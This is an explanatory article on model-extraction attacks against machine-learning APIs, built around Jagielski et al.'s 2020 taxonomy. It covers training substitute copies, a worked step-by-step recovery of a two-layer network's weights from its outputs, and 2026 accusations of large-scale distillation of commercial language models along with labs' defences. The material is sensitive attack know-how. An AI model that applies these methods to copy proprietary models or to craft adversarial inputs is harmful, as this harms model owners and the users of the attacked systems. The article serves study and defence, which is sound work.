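# "High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks" (Jagielski et al., USENIX Security 2020)

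## Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence as goals of model extraction

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model, or recovering its parameters, by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. It is possible because many companies sell access to a model without handing over the model. A customer sends an image or a row of data to an application programming interface (API), and the provider's server runs the model and returns a prediction, usually for a small fee per query. The parameters, the numbers set during training, stay on the server. Researchers call the hidden model the victim or the oracle.

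In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2020), Matthew Jagielski and colleagues argued that a "copy" of a model can mean several things, and that attackers should decide which one they want before choosing a method. Jagielski was then at Northeastern University and Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, and his co-authors Nicholas Carlini, David Berthelot, Alex Kurakin and Nicolas Papernot were at Google Brain. They posted a first version in September 2019 as "High-Fidelity Extraction of Neural Network Models" and presented the final version at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2020.

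Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had already copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, using models in their own accounts as the victims. Their simplest target was two-class logistic regression, which adds a constant β to a weighted sum of d input features, w·x, and converts the result into a probability f(x) = σ(w·x + β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Because σ has an inverse, each probability the API returns gives one linear equation, w·x + β = σ⁻¹(f(x)), so d + 1 independent queries are enough to solve for the d + 1 unknowns. On their test datasets this took 41 queries on average. They also copied neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, using an average of 5,410 queries to reach more than 99.9% agreement with the originals.

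They called that agreement "extraction accuracy", although it measures how well the copy matches the victim, not how often the copy is right. They acknowledged in a footnote that a copy can predict the true labels better than the victim does and still match the victim badly. The 2020 taxonomy builds on this distinction.

### Logits, softmax and ReLU

The networks are classifiers. In a two-layer network, each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output layer then takes a weighted sum of the hidden values for each class, producing raw scores called logits.

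A function called softmax converts logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the factor e⁵ cancels. Someone who sees every probability can therefore work out the logits up to an additive constant shared by all of them.

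In a ReLU network, the logits are a linear function of the input as long as no neuron switches between zero and positive. The network as a whole is therefore piecewise linear.

### Four goals, from the strictest down

Write O for the victim and Ô for the copy. The strictest goal is exact extraction, where Ô has the same architecture and the same weights as O. Nobody can achieve this from outputs alone, because different weights can produce the same outputs. Take one hidden neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a. For any positive number c,

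a · ReLU(w·x + b) = (a/c) · ReLU(cw·x + cb)

so multiplying everything that goes into the neuron by c and dividing what comes out by c changes nothing. Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight of 2, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 6. On the input 2 it contributes 6 × 3 = 18. Double the incoming weight and bias to 4 and −2, halve the outgoing weight to 3, and the contribution is 3 × 6 = 18 again. The same holds on every other input. Neurons can also trade places, weights and all, since the output layer only adds up their contributions. A hidden layer of h neurons has h! orderings that no query can tell apart.

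Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, still list recovering "the precise weights and biases" among attackers' goals. An attacker who sees only outputs can recover them at best up to rescaling and reordering.

The next goal down, functional equivalence, allows for this. It requires that

Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input x

and says nothing about the weights. It is the most that queries can deliver.

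Fidelity relaxes "every possible input" to inputs that the attacker cares about. The attacker picks a distribution D_F over inputs and a similarity function S that scores two outputs as matching or not, then tries to maximise

Pr[ S(Ô(x), O(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn from D_F.

Jagielski and colleagues use the simplest S, which counts a match when both models give the same top label. Tramèr and colleagues also used a stricter comparison, taking half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' full lists of probabilities.

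Task accuracy drops the victim from the formula altogether. With input and true label (x, y) drawn from the task distribution D_A, the attacker maximises

Pr[ top label of Ô(x) = y ].

When the goal is task accuracy, the victim is only a means of getting a good classifier. Later authors have mostly kept the three achievable goals and dropped exact extraction. For example, *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) credits the 2020 paper with functional equivalence, fidelity and task accuracy.

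A functionally equivalent copy has 100% fidelity on any distribution and the same accuracy as the victim. However, a copy built for accuracy can be more accurate than the victim, so the three goals are not strictly ordered.

### How far accuracy and fidelity can diverge

Suppose a victim model classifies ten inputs and gets eight right. A copy that gives the same ten answers, including the two mistakes, has 80% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A copy that gets all ten right has 100% accuracy but 80% fidelity, because it disagrees with the victim on the two inputs the victim got wrong.

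For the general relation, let a be the victim's accuracy, b the copy's accuracy, and r the share of inputs that both models get right.

- Both are right on r, and there they agree.
- Exactly one is right on (a − r) + (b − r), and there they must disagree.
- Both are wrong on 1 − a − b + r, and there they agree only if they give the same wrong label.

Fidelity is therefore at least r. The share on which both are wrong cannot be negative, so r is at least a + b − 1. At the other end, fidelity is at most 1 minus the share on which exactly one is right, or 1 − a − b + 2r, and r cannot exceed the smaller of a and b. Putting these together:

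a + b − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|

For the copy that is always right, a = 0.8 and b = 1, so both bounds on fidelity are 0.8. If two models are each 80% accurate, fidelity can be anywhere from 60% to 100%, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that one is a faithful copy of the other. At 95% accuracy each, the range narrows to between 90% and 100%. The distinction between accuracy and fidelity can therefore matter most when the victim makes many mistakes.

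Fidelity also depends on where it is measured. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates this with three straight lines drawn through a set of labelled points. The first is the victim's decision boundary, which misclassifies four points. The second runs at a slightly different angle but classifies every point as the victim does. It has perfect fidelity on those points but is not functionally equivalent to the victim, because the two would disagree on a new point that fell between the lines. The third classifies the four points correctly, which makes it more accurate than the victim but lowers its fidelity.

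The effect appears in measurements by Tramèr and colleagues, who tested their copies on held-out data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. A neural network copy made with 1,112 queries agreed with its victim on 98.17% of the held-out data but only 94.32% of the uniform inputs. With ten times as many queries, both figures were above 99.9%.

### Theft and reconnaissance

Jagielski and colleagues tie accuracy to theft and fidelity to reconnaissance. A thief, as Jagielski and Papernot put it, "simply wants to stop paying for the API", and has no use for the victim's mistakes. Those mistakes matter to an attacker on reconnaissance, who wants the copy to help with a further attack on the victim. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) adopts both labels and uses the terms "theft-motivated" and "reconnaissance-motivated" attacks.

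Two further attacks are the standard examples. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The usual methods for making one need the model's gradients, which measure how its output changes with small changes to the input, and which an attacker can compute from a copy. Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, and it relies on quirks in how the victim model responds to that record.

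Pairing theft with accuracy is sensible, but the link is looser than it sounds. Tramèr and colleagues considered a customer who extracts a model to avoid further query charges, yet they measured success by how closely the copy's predictions agreed with the victim's. That makes sense for logistic regression, where solving the equations gives the victim's own parameters and so cannot produce a more accurate copy. A thief therefore accepts fidelity when it is easy to achieve.

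One of their reconnaissance experiments supports the pairing well. The victim was a face classifier for 40 people, and the aim was to reconstruct a recognisable face for each. Doing this through the API would have taken around 800,000 queries. They instead used 41,216 queries to make a copy whose probabilities differed from the victim's by roughly one part in a thousand, and ran the reconstruction on the copy. The resulting faces were visually indistinguishable from those reconstructed from the victim.

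A copy that often disagrees with the victim on ordinary inputs can still be used to make adversarial examples that fool it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, seeing only the labels it returned. They trained two copies, altered test images to fool the copies, and sent the altered images to the victim. The victim had an accuracy of 94.97%, and the copies had accuracies of 81.20% and 67.00%. By the bounds above, the weaker copy agreed with the victim on at most about 72% of ordinary digits (the figure is approximate because MetaMind measured the victim's accuracy on a different set of images). The victim still misclassified 78.72% of the images made with that copy, compared with 84.24% of those made with the better one.

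Papernot and colleagues concluded from a second experiment on traffic signs that there is "no strong correlation between substitute accuracy and transferability". Their results on digits are less clear-cut. Of nine copies with different architectures, the three with accuracies below 72% produced adversarial examples that fooled the victim 43% to 54% of the time, while examples from the six more accurate copies fooled it 61% to 76% of the time. An attacker may sometimes not even need a faithful copy, since *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that adversarial examples often transfer between models with different architectures and training sets, as long as both models perform the same task.

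Much seems to depend on how large a change the attacker can make. The images that fooled MetaMind's classifier had large changes, of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, made four copies of one image classifier with 2,000 queries each and varied the size of the change.

| Fidelity of the copy | Victim fooled, change of 0.03 | Victim fooled, change of 0.15 |
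|---|---|---|
| 41.27% | 18.44% | 88.71% |
| 45.02% | 16.77% | 86.49% |
| 70.19% | 42.69% | 89.66% |
| 76.40% | 43.99% | 89.35% |

Fidelity hardly matters when the change is large, but when it is small, the two faithful copies do more than twice as well. Zhao and colleagues also pre-trained the copies differently, so fidelity may not be the whole cause, but the pattern fits the theory. An attacker who must keep the change hard to notice needs to know where the victim's decision boundary runs, while a large change crosses the boundary of nearly any model trained for the task.

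### What the attacker can see and know

The goal is half of the threat model in the 2020 paper. The other half is what the attacker has to work with, and here Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels of access, each more revealing than the one before:

1. the top label only (hard-label access);
2. the top label with its confidence score;
3. the labels and scores of the k most likely classes;
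4. the scores of all classes;
5. the raw logits.

The steps differ in size. Going from all scores to logits adds only the shared constant that softmax removes. Going from a score to a bare label loses far more information. In logistic regression, for example, a probability gives an exact equation in the weights, while a label shows only which side of the boundary the input is on. When Tramèr and colleagues restricted themselves to labels, their attacks on multiclass regressions and neural networks needed up to 100 times as many queries. A provider may also cap the number of queries.

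An attacker's knowledge is separate from their access to the victim model. The attacker may know the task well enough to collect suitable unlabelled data, or have a public model to start from. They may also know details of the victim, such as its architecture, training procedure or training data. These details are sometimes public, for example when the owner has released a smaller version or has built the victim on a well-known pre-trained model. The attacker can usually discover the list of classes easily by querying the victim, but the input features are harder to guess.

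How much it helps an attacker to know the target's architecture depends on the attack. Papernot and colleagues found that the copy's architecture had a limited effect on their results, with the largest drop when they removed all convolutional layers, which are designed for images. An attacker who wants to compute the target's weights has to know or assume its architecture.

With goals and access laid out, the authors could sort earlier attacks that had all gone by the same name. Besides the work above, their list includes a method by Milli and colleagues for computing a network's weights from its gradients, one by Batina and colleagues that reads weights off a chip's power consumption, and Knockoff Nets, by Orekondy and colleagues, which trains a copy on the victim's answers to a large pool of images. Five of the entries:

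| Attack | Method | Victim | Goal | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | tracing paths | decision tree | functional equivalence | probabilities, labels |
| Papernot and colleagues | training a copy | neural network | fidelity | labels |
| Orekondy and colleagues | training a copy | neural network | task accuracy | probabilities |
| Milli and colleagues | direct recovery (in theory) | two-layer network | functional equivalence | gradients, logits |
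| Batina and colleagues | direct recovery | neural network | functional equivalence | power consumption |

Both of the listed neural-network attacks that aim for functional equivalence need information that an ordinary API does not return, either gradients or physical measurements of the hardware. Attackers who had only predictions trained their copies and aimed for fidelity or accuracy instead.

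## Copying a model by training on its answers

The most direct way to copy a model is to use it as a teacher. In a learning-based attack, the attacker:

1. collects inputs of the kind the victim handles, without needing to know the right answers;
2. sends them to the victim and records the labels and scores that come back;
3. trains a new network until its answers come close to the recorded ones.

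Training needs a measure of closeness, and the usual one is cross-entropy. If the victim gives class k the probability p_k and the copy gives it q_k, the loss on that input is

H(p, q) = −(p₁ log q₁ + … + p_K log q_K)

which is smallest when the two lists are the same. Suppose the victim answers 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A copy that gives each class one third has a loss of 1.10, and a copy that matches the victim exactly has a loss of 0.83. Gradient descent averages the loss over a batch of inputs, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats.

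Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. It often involves evening out the teacher's probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. Jagielski and colleagues used T = 1.5, which turns 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 into about 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15, so the less likely classes count for more in training.

### A victim trained on a billion images

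As a realistic victim, the paper uses an image classifier with 193 million parameters that Facebook researchers had trained on 1 billion Instagram images. The classifier was then state of the art on ImageNet, a public benchmark with 1,000 classes. Its top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes, was 97.2%.

The attacker had either all 1.3 million of ImageNet's training images or a tenth of them, and trained on the victim's labels instead of ImageNet's own. The attack counted as a success if the victim's labels produced a better classifier than ImageNet's did. A ResNet-v2-200 network trained on all the images reached a top-5 accuracy of 93.70% with ImageNet's labels and 94.26% with the victim's.

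Training on the victim's answers removed about a tenth of the errors but closed only about 16% of the gap between the 93.70% top-5 accuracy reached without queries and the victim's 97.2%. Top-5 agreement with the victim rose from 95.11% to 96.24%. Most of this fidelity existed before the attacker sent any queries, because both models had learned the same task.

Withholding most of the victim's scores made little difference. When the attacker saw only the five highest probabilities, the copy's accuracy was 94.21%.

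### Getting more from fewer queries

An attacker who pays per query may have many more images than they can afford to label. Semi-supervised learning trains on the labelled and unlabelled images together, and the unlabelled ones require no queries.

One such method gives the network a second task. It shows the network each image turned by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and asks which rotation it is looking at. The attacker knows the answer without asking the victim. With N images, R_j for the jth rotation and r for the network's guess, the extra loss is

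(1/4N) · Σᵢ Σⱼ H(j, r(R_j xᵢ))

A network that can identify which way up a dog should be has learned something about dogs, which helps with the main task. The table gives results for ResNet-v2-200 when the attacker labelled 10% of ImageNet, about 130,000 images.

| Source of labels | Rotation task | Top-5 accuracy | Top-5 fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no | 83.50% | 84.96% |
| Victim | no | 84.81% | 86.36% |
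| ImageNet | yes | 85.10% | 86.29% |
| Victim | yes | 86.17% | 88.16% |

For this network, the gain from the victim's labels is 1.9 points in the paper's running text but 1.31 in its table of results. The rotation task gave about as large a gain as access to the victim, but it gave almost none for the smaller ResNet-v2-50.

The gains were much larger with MixMatch, a method that Berthelot, Carlini, Papernot and others published in 2019. In MixMatch, the network predicts labels for the unlabelled images and trains on those predictions, with various safeguards against reinforcing its own errors. Jagielski and colleagues tried it on two sets of small colour images, each with ten classes: SVHN, which shows house numbers, and CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles. The victim models had accuracies of 97.36% on SVHN and 95.75% on CIFAR-10. The figures below are the copies' accuracies.

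| Dataset | Training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | labelled images only | 79.25% | 89.47% | 94.25% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.82% | 96.87% | 97.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | labelled images only | 53.35% | 73.47% | 86.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 87.98% | 90.63% | 93.29% |

On both SVHN and CIFAR-10, training with MixMatch on 250 queries produced a more accurate copy than training without it on 4,000. The paper's claim that its attacks are 16 times more query-efficient than earlier ones comes from this comparison. Fidelity was close to accuracy, reaching 97.61% on SVHN and 93.99% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 queries.

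### Why two copies of one victim disagree

Jagielski and colleagues were much less hopeful about using training to reproduce a victim model exactly. Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random batches. Even the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can vary, which changes the last digits of the sum. Two runs on the same data therefore end with different weights. They reasoned that if the resulting copies disagree about an input, the answer there depends on chance rather than on the victim, so the attack cannot guarantee fidelity.

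Jagielski et al. measured how often copies agreed with the victim model, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The attacker was unusually strong because it knew exactly how the owner had trained the victim. They ran each version of the attack ten times. The versions differed in whether the copy shared the victim's random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the order of the batches. They measured agreement on ordinary test images, on adversarial examples made with the victim, and on random noise.

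| Inputs | Both seeds shared | Batch order only | Starting weights only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

With both seeds shared, runs differed only in the processor's rounding, yet the models agreed on only 93.7% of test images. Jagielski et al. concluded that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4% agreement. Sharing seeds made little difference on test images, where sharing one of them gave slightly lower agreement than sharing neither. On the other inputs, sharing both raised agreement by about six percentage points.

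The disagreements were mainly on unusual images. When the test images were ranked by how typical each was of its class, nearly all of the 90 trained models gave the same answers on roughly the more typical half. An attacker who copies a model for reconnaissance may care most about unusual and adversarial inputs.

The paper also makes a theoretical argument, based on a 2019 result by Das, Gollapudi, Kumar and Panigrahy about statistical-query learners. These learners receive only noisy averages over the data, not individual examples. Gradient descent is usually counted among them, since each step uses a gradient averaged over a batch. For networks with random weights, the number of samples such a learner needs grows exponentially with depth h. The paper writes this as exp(O(h)), although the usual notation for a minimum would be exp(Ω(h)).

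An attacker might want to compute the weights directly because the theorem doesn't apply to methods that examine the network at individually chosen points. The theorem is weak evidence about any particular victim, since it concerns networks with random weights, and the networks that companies sell access to are trained and may be far easier to learn. The argument therefore depends mostly on the experiment.

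### How firm is the ceiling?

The figure of 93.4% belongs to one dataset and one way of training. The same paper has higher figures from learning-based attacks, including the 97.61% on SVHN. It even has higher ones on Fashion-MNIST itself, from a preliminary trial of gradient matching, an idea of Milli and colleagues. Gradient matching trains the copy f to match the victim's slopes as well as its answers, by minimising

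Σᵢ [ H(O(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)) + α · |∇O(xᵢ) − ∇f(xᵢ)|² ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input and α sets how much the slopes count. This raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5%. An ordinary API doesn't return gradients, so the attack isn't practical as it stands. But the starting figure of 95%, without gradient matching, was already above the supposed limit.

The experiment also kept the queries fixed. A real attacker can look for inputs on which the copy and the victim disagree and train on those. Several later attacks work this way, including data-free model extraction (DFME), which trains a second network to generate such inputs and needs no existing images.

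In *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) set out to overturn the 2020 conclusion. They first confirmed that ordinary training falls short of high fidelity. ActiveThief, an attack that picks its queries from a pool of real data, reached only 94.25% fidelity on CIFAR-10, even with the victim's architecture, starting weights, training data and optimiser settings.

They then changed how the copy is trained, but used existing attacks to choose the queries. Their method uses some queries to make a rough statistical estimate of the victim's weights and starts training the copy from that estimate. It makes each layer of the copy five times as wide as the victim's, so that more neurons have a chance of ending up close to one of the victim's. Finally, it trains the copy again on every answer collected. The table shows the fidelity of three attacks with and without these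 changes. MAZE, like DFME, generates its own inputs.

| Victim's task | Attack | Ordinary training | Wider copy only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | DFME | 58.63% | 92.66% | 94.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MAZE | 71.47% | 92.53% | 96.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 91.35% | 97.92% | 98.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAZE | 68.82% | 71.58% | 82.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | ActiveThief | 83.54% | 87.34% | 87.86% |

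So 93.4% is not a general limit on learning, and on Fashion-MNIST itself a copy has now exceeded it by three points. The comparison is loose, because the victims were different networks and Xiao and colleagues allowed up to 10 million queries on Fashion-MNIST and 50 million on CIFAR-10. In most rows, the extra width accounted for most of the improvement. The improvement also carried over to reconnaissance, with the share of adversarial examples that transferred from a MAZE copy to the victim rising from 16.67% to 98.82% on Fashion-MNIST.

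The weaker form of the 2020 argument still holds. The best of these copies disagrees with its victim on about 1% of test images, and agreement on test images is much weaker than agreement on every possible input. Xiao and colleagues also derived their own estimate of the number of queries needed to match neurons in every layer, and it also grows exponentially with depth.

### How much the attacker's own data contributes

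Sending 50 million queries to copy a classifier of small images is hard to justify financially. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) estimated that labeling the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 commercially would cost $2,000 to $2,400. An attacker who sends 20 million invented queries therefore saves money only if each costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who already has 3,000 suitable images can pay up to $0.80 for each label.

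The researchers, who include Papernot, a co-author of the 2020 paper, argue more broadly that learning-based attacks succeed mainly because of the data the attacker brings. They gave attackers different shares of the victim's own training images and nothing else. With 10% of CIFAR-10's images, the copy reached 79.21% accuracy, against the victim's 95.54%, and with half of them it reached 92.09%. Adding queries from other sources helped attackers who had very little suitable data, but an attacker with half the images gained at most 1.4%.

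"High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks" reports that copies trained on the true labels came out nearly the same as copies trained on the victim model's answers. It also made little difference whether the victim returned full probabilities or only a label. The victim served only as a source of labels, and labels from other sources can sometimes cost less.

The MixMatch results fit this reading. The attacker had the victim's entire training set without the labels, and at 250 queries on CIFAR-10, using the unlabelled images raised accuracy by almost 35 points. The low query count depends on already having those 50,000 images.

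Some attackers do have the data, since someone who wants to run a stolen model presumably has inputs to classify, as Jagielski and colleagues note. Labels can also be expensive, and Shafran and colleagues give medical data as a case where querying a victim's model might be worthwhile. Their study covered only attacks aimed at accuracy, so it did not assess how useful a faithful copy is for reconnaissance.

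The comparison with true labels also favours the paper's conclusion, because the victim was trained on those same labels. Answers from a victim trained on much more data than the attacker can get might help the copy more. In the ImageNet experiment, which tested this, the victim had trained on hundreds of times as many images as the attacker had, and its answers improved the copy by only 0.56 points.

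A classifier's answer conveys little of what the model has learned, though. A language model can return a worked solution, and few people would write thousands of those for a few cents each.

### Distillation of language models in 2026

Distillation became a political dispute in 2026, when American AI companies accused Chinese ones of distilling their models on a huge scale. In the 2020 taxonomy, the goal would be task accuracy, because the accused companies supposedly wanted models that do the work well and had no evident use for the originals' mistakes. They were also improving models of their own, whereas the attacker in the ImageNet experiment trained a copy from scratch.

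In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of extracting capabilities from its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, with over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. It said the labs mainly targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" that labs routinely apply to their own models. It objected to competitors doing it without permission, and to the likelihood that the resulting models would lack safeguards against misuse.

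The US government repeated the accusation in September, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse the same three labs, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of taking billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

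These are accusations, and some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, well after R1 first came out in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then the dates they give for the distillation are wrong. Anthropic competes with the labs it accused and used its report to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. It said it had identified the labs with "high confidence", but its report includes no reply from any of the three.

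The accusers also haven't settled how much the distilled data contributed. Anthropic attributes the Chinese labs' progress "in significant part" to American models but doesn't estimate how good those labs' models would have been otherwise. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they commit to new restrictions on AI models.

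The best evidence on this comes from tests the American companies ran themselves. In October, Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning that Claude Opus 4.8 writes before it answers, and another on summaries of that reasoning. Xu Chao (许超, 2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that the first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the second scored 71.8%. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI found the same ordering on coding and defensive security tasks. Shafran and colleagues had found that richer answers hardly helped with image classifiers, but in Anthropic's test the student trained on full reasoning scored 8.6 points higher than the one trained on summaries. Neither score shows how a student would do without Claude's help.

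Both companies have responded by guarding their models' reasoning. Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence pointed to a fall of around 90% to 99% in the data distillers were collecting. That figure measures reasoning tokens, according to the company's statement quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), and it can include only the extraction Anthropic detects. Xu reports that the defences also led Anthropic to turn away paying traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. O'Shei objects that customers lose out too, because visible reasoning often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

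## Recovering the weights of a two-layer network from its outputs

Direct recovery avoids the randomness of training by computing the victim's weights instead of learning them. It works because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each hidden neuron puts a bend in the output at the inputs where it switches on, and the position and sharpness of the bend depend on that neuron's weights. An attacker who finds every bend can work out the whole network.

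Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They were interested in services that explain a prediction by returning its gradient. For a two-layer network without biases,

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + a_h·ReLU(w_h·x)

the gradient at x is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the neurons that are on. Two points on either side of a single bend have gradients that differ by aᵢwᵢ, which is that neuron's weight vector up to scale and sign. Milli and colleagues proved that on the order of h log h gradient queries are enough for h neurons, provided that the weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

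Jagielski and colleagues presented their attack as the first practical one to need only ordinary outputs. Milli and colleagues had already described an attack in an appendix that could, in theory, estimate each gradient from outputs by changing the d input features one at a time. But their proof assumes exact arithmetic, and according to Jagielski and Papernot, the algorithm fails with the rounded numbers that computers use. The 2020 attack works in 64-bit arithmetic on trained networks with biases. It also finds the bends in the network's function with fewer queries, uses a simpler test for the signs of the weights, and includes a way to repair the remaining errors.

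### What the attacker needs

The attack makes four main assumptions:

- The victim has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and the layer is narrower than the input (h < d).
- The neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent.
- The API returns logits as 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits.
- The attacker can submit any input, valid or not.

In the experiments, the input had at least 100 more dimensions than the hidden layer, which makes linear dependence among the hidden units' weight vectors very unlikely.

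The other two are harder to meet in practice. An attacker who sees every probability at full precision could use differences between their logarithms, because softmax's shared constant cancels, but few services return 16 digits. The attack also needs unusual inputs. The search follows a random line for up to h² in each direction, so pixels that normally lie between 0 and 1 can reach the thousands, and later steps need changes far smaller than one brightness level. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would rule out both.

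### The four phases on a small network

Suppose the victim is

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − 6x₂ + 3) + 1

and the attacker can query it but doesn't know the numbers.

The attack begins with a critical point search. A critical point is an input at which one neuron's input is exactly zero. The attacker picks a line, here x₂ = 0, and measures the slope at two places by querying pairs of inputs that are very close together. At x₁ = −2 the output is 1 and the slope is 0. At x₁ = 1 the output is 13 and the slope is 6. If there is only one bend in between, it must be where the two straight lines meet:

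1 = 13 + 6(x₁ − 1), so x₁ = −1

To check, the attacker queries (−1, 0), and the victim returns 1, the output predicted from the lines. A different answer would mean that the interval contained several bends, so the attacker would split it and try again. Ordinary binary search, which Milli and colleagues used, needs about one step for each bit of precision, whereas this method needs a fixed number of queries once it has isolated a bend. In a larger network, a random line crosses each neuron's critical points exactly once, because the neuron's input either rises or falls steadily along the line.

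Next comes weight recovery. At a critical point x*, the attacker measures how much the slope changes along a direction e:

[f(x* + εe) − 2f(x*) + f(x* − εe)] / ε = a·|w·e|

where w is the neuron's incoming weights, a is its outgoing weight and ε is a small step. Every other neuron behaves linearly near x*, so its contribution cancels. At (−1, 0) the slope changes by 6 along x₁ and by 12 along x₂, so the two weights are in the ratio 1:2, ignoring signs.

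These measurements don't give the weights' signs because the output bends the same way whichever side the attacker approaches from. To compare the signs, the attacker moves along both axes at once, in the direction (1, 1). Weights with the same sign would give a change in slope of 6 + 12 = 18. The measured change is 6, so the signs are opposite and the ratio is 1:−2. The scale of a ReLU neuron's weights is arbitrary, so the attacker can set the first weight to 1 and the second to −2. The neuron's input must be zero at (−1, 0), so the bias is 1.

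The neuron is now either ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) or ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂ − 1). Both bend along the same line but are active on opposite sides of it, and measurements at the bend don't distinguish them. The third phase, sign recovery, determines which is correct by starting from a point where every hidden neuron's input is zero, such as (1, 1), and stepping in a direction that changes only one neuron's input. The victim returns 1 at (1, 1), 7 at (2, 1) and 1 at (0, 1). The output changes only when x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 becomes positive, so the neuron is ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1).

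Jagielski and colleagues leave the bias out of their description of this step. They look for a point z where the weights times z equal zero, which is enough only if the biases are also zero. In the example, (0, 0) would qualify, but the neuron's input there is 3. The outputs at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0) are 1, 7 and 13, so neither neighbour matches the middle and the test fails. Including the bias when solving for z fixes this. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) give a version that does so in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, starting from a critical point of the neuron.

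The last phase is the output layer. With the hidden layer known, the output is a·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) + c, and only a and c are missing. The queries already made are enough: the hidden value is 0 at (1, 1), so c = 1, and it is 1 at (2, 1), so a + c = 7 and a = 6. With many neurons and classes the attacker does the same by least squares, choosing the weights that minimise the total squared error. The result is

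6·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) + 1

which is the victim with a factor of 3 moved from the incoming weights to the outgoing one.

Sign recovery is the step that needs the narrow hidden layer, because the attacker has to change one neuron's input while holding all the others still. Daniely and Granot (2021) removed this requirement in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*. Since ReLU(u) = ReLU(−u) + u, an attacker who guesses a sign wrongly can correct the copy by adding a linear function of the input. They proved that this recovers two-layer networks of any width exactly, except in special cases that a tiny random change to the weights almost always avoids.

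### Results on trained networks

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers for MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The table shows how often the copy gave the same label as the victim. The last two columns come from the 2019 version of the paper and are for test images with random noise added to every pixel. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white.

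| Hidden neurons | Parameters (approx.) | Queries | Test images | Noisy images | Noisy images, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12,500 | 2^17.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 25,000 | 2^18.2 | 100% | 99.78% | 99.85% |
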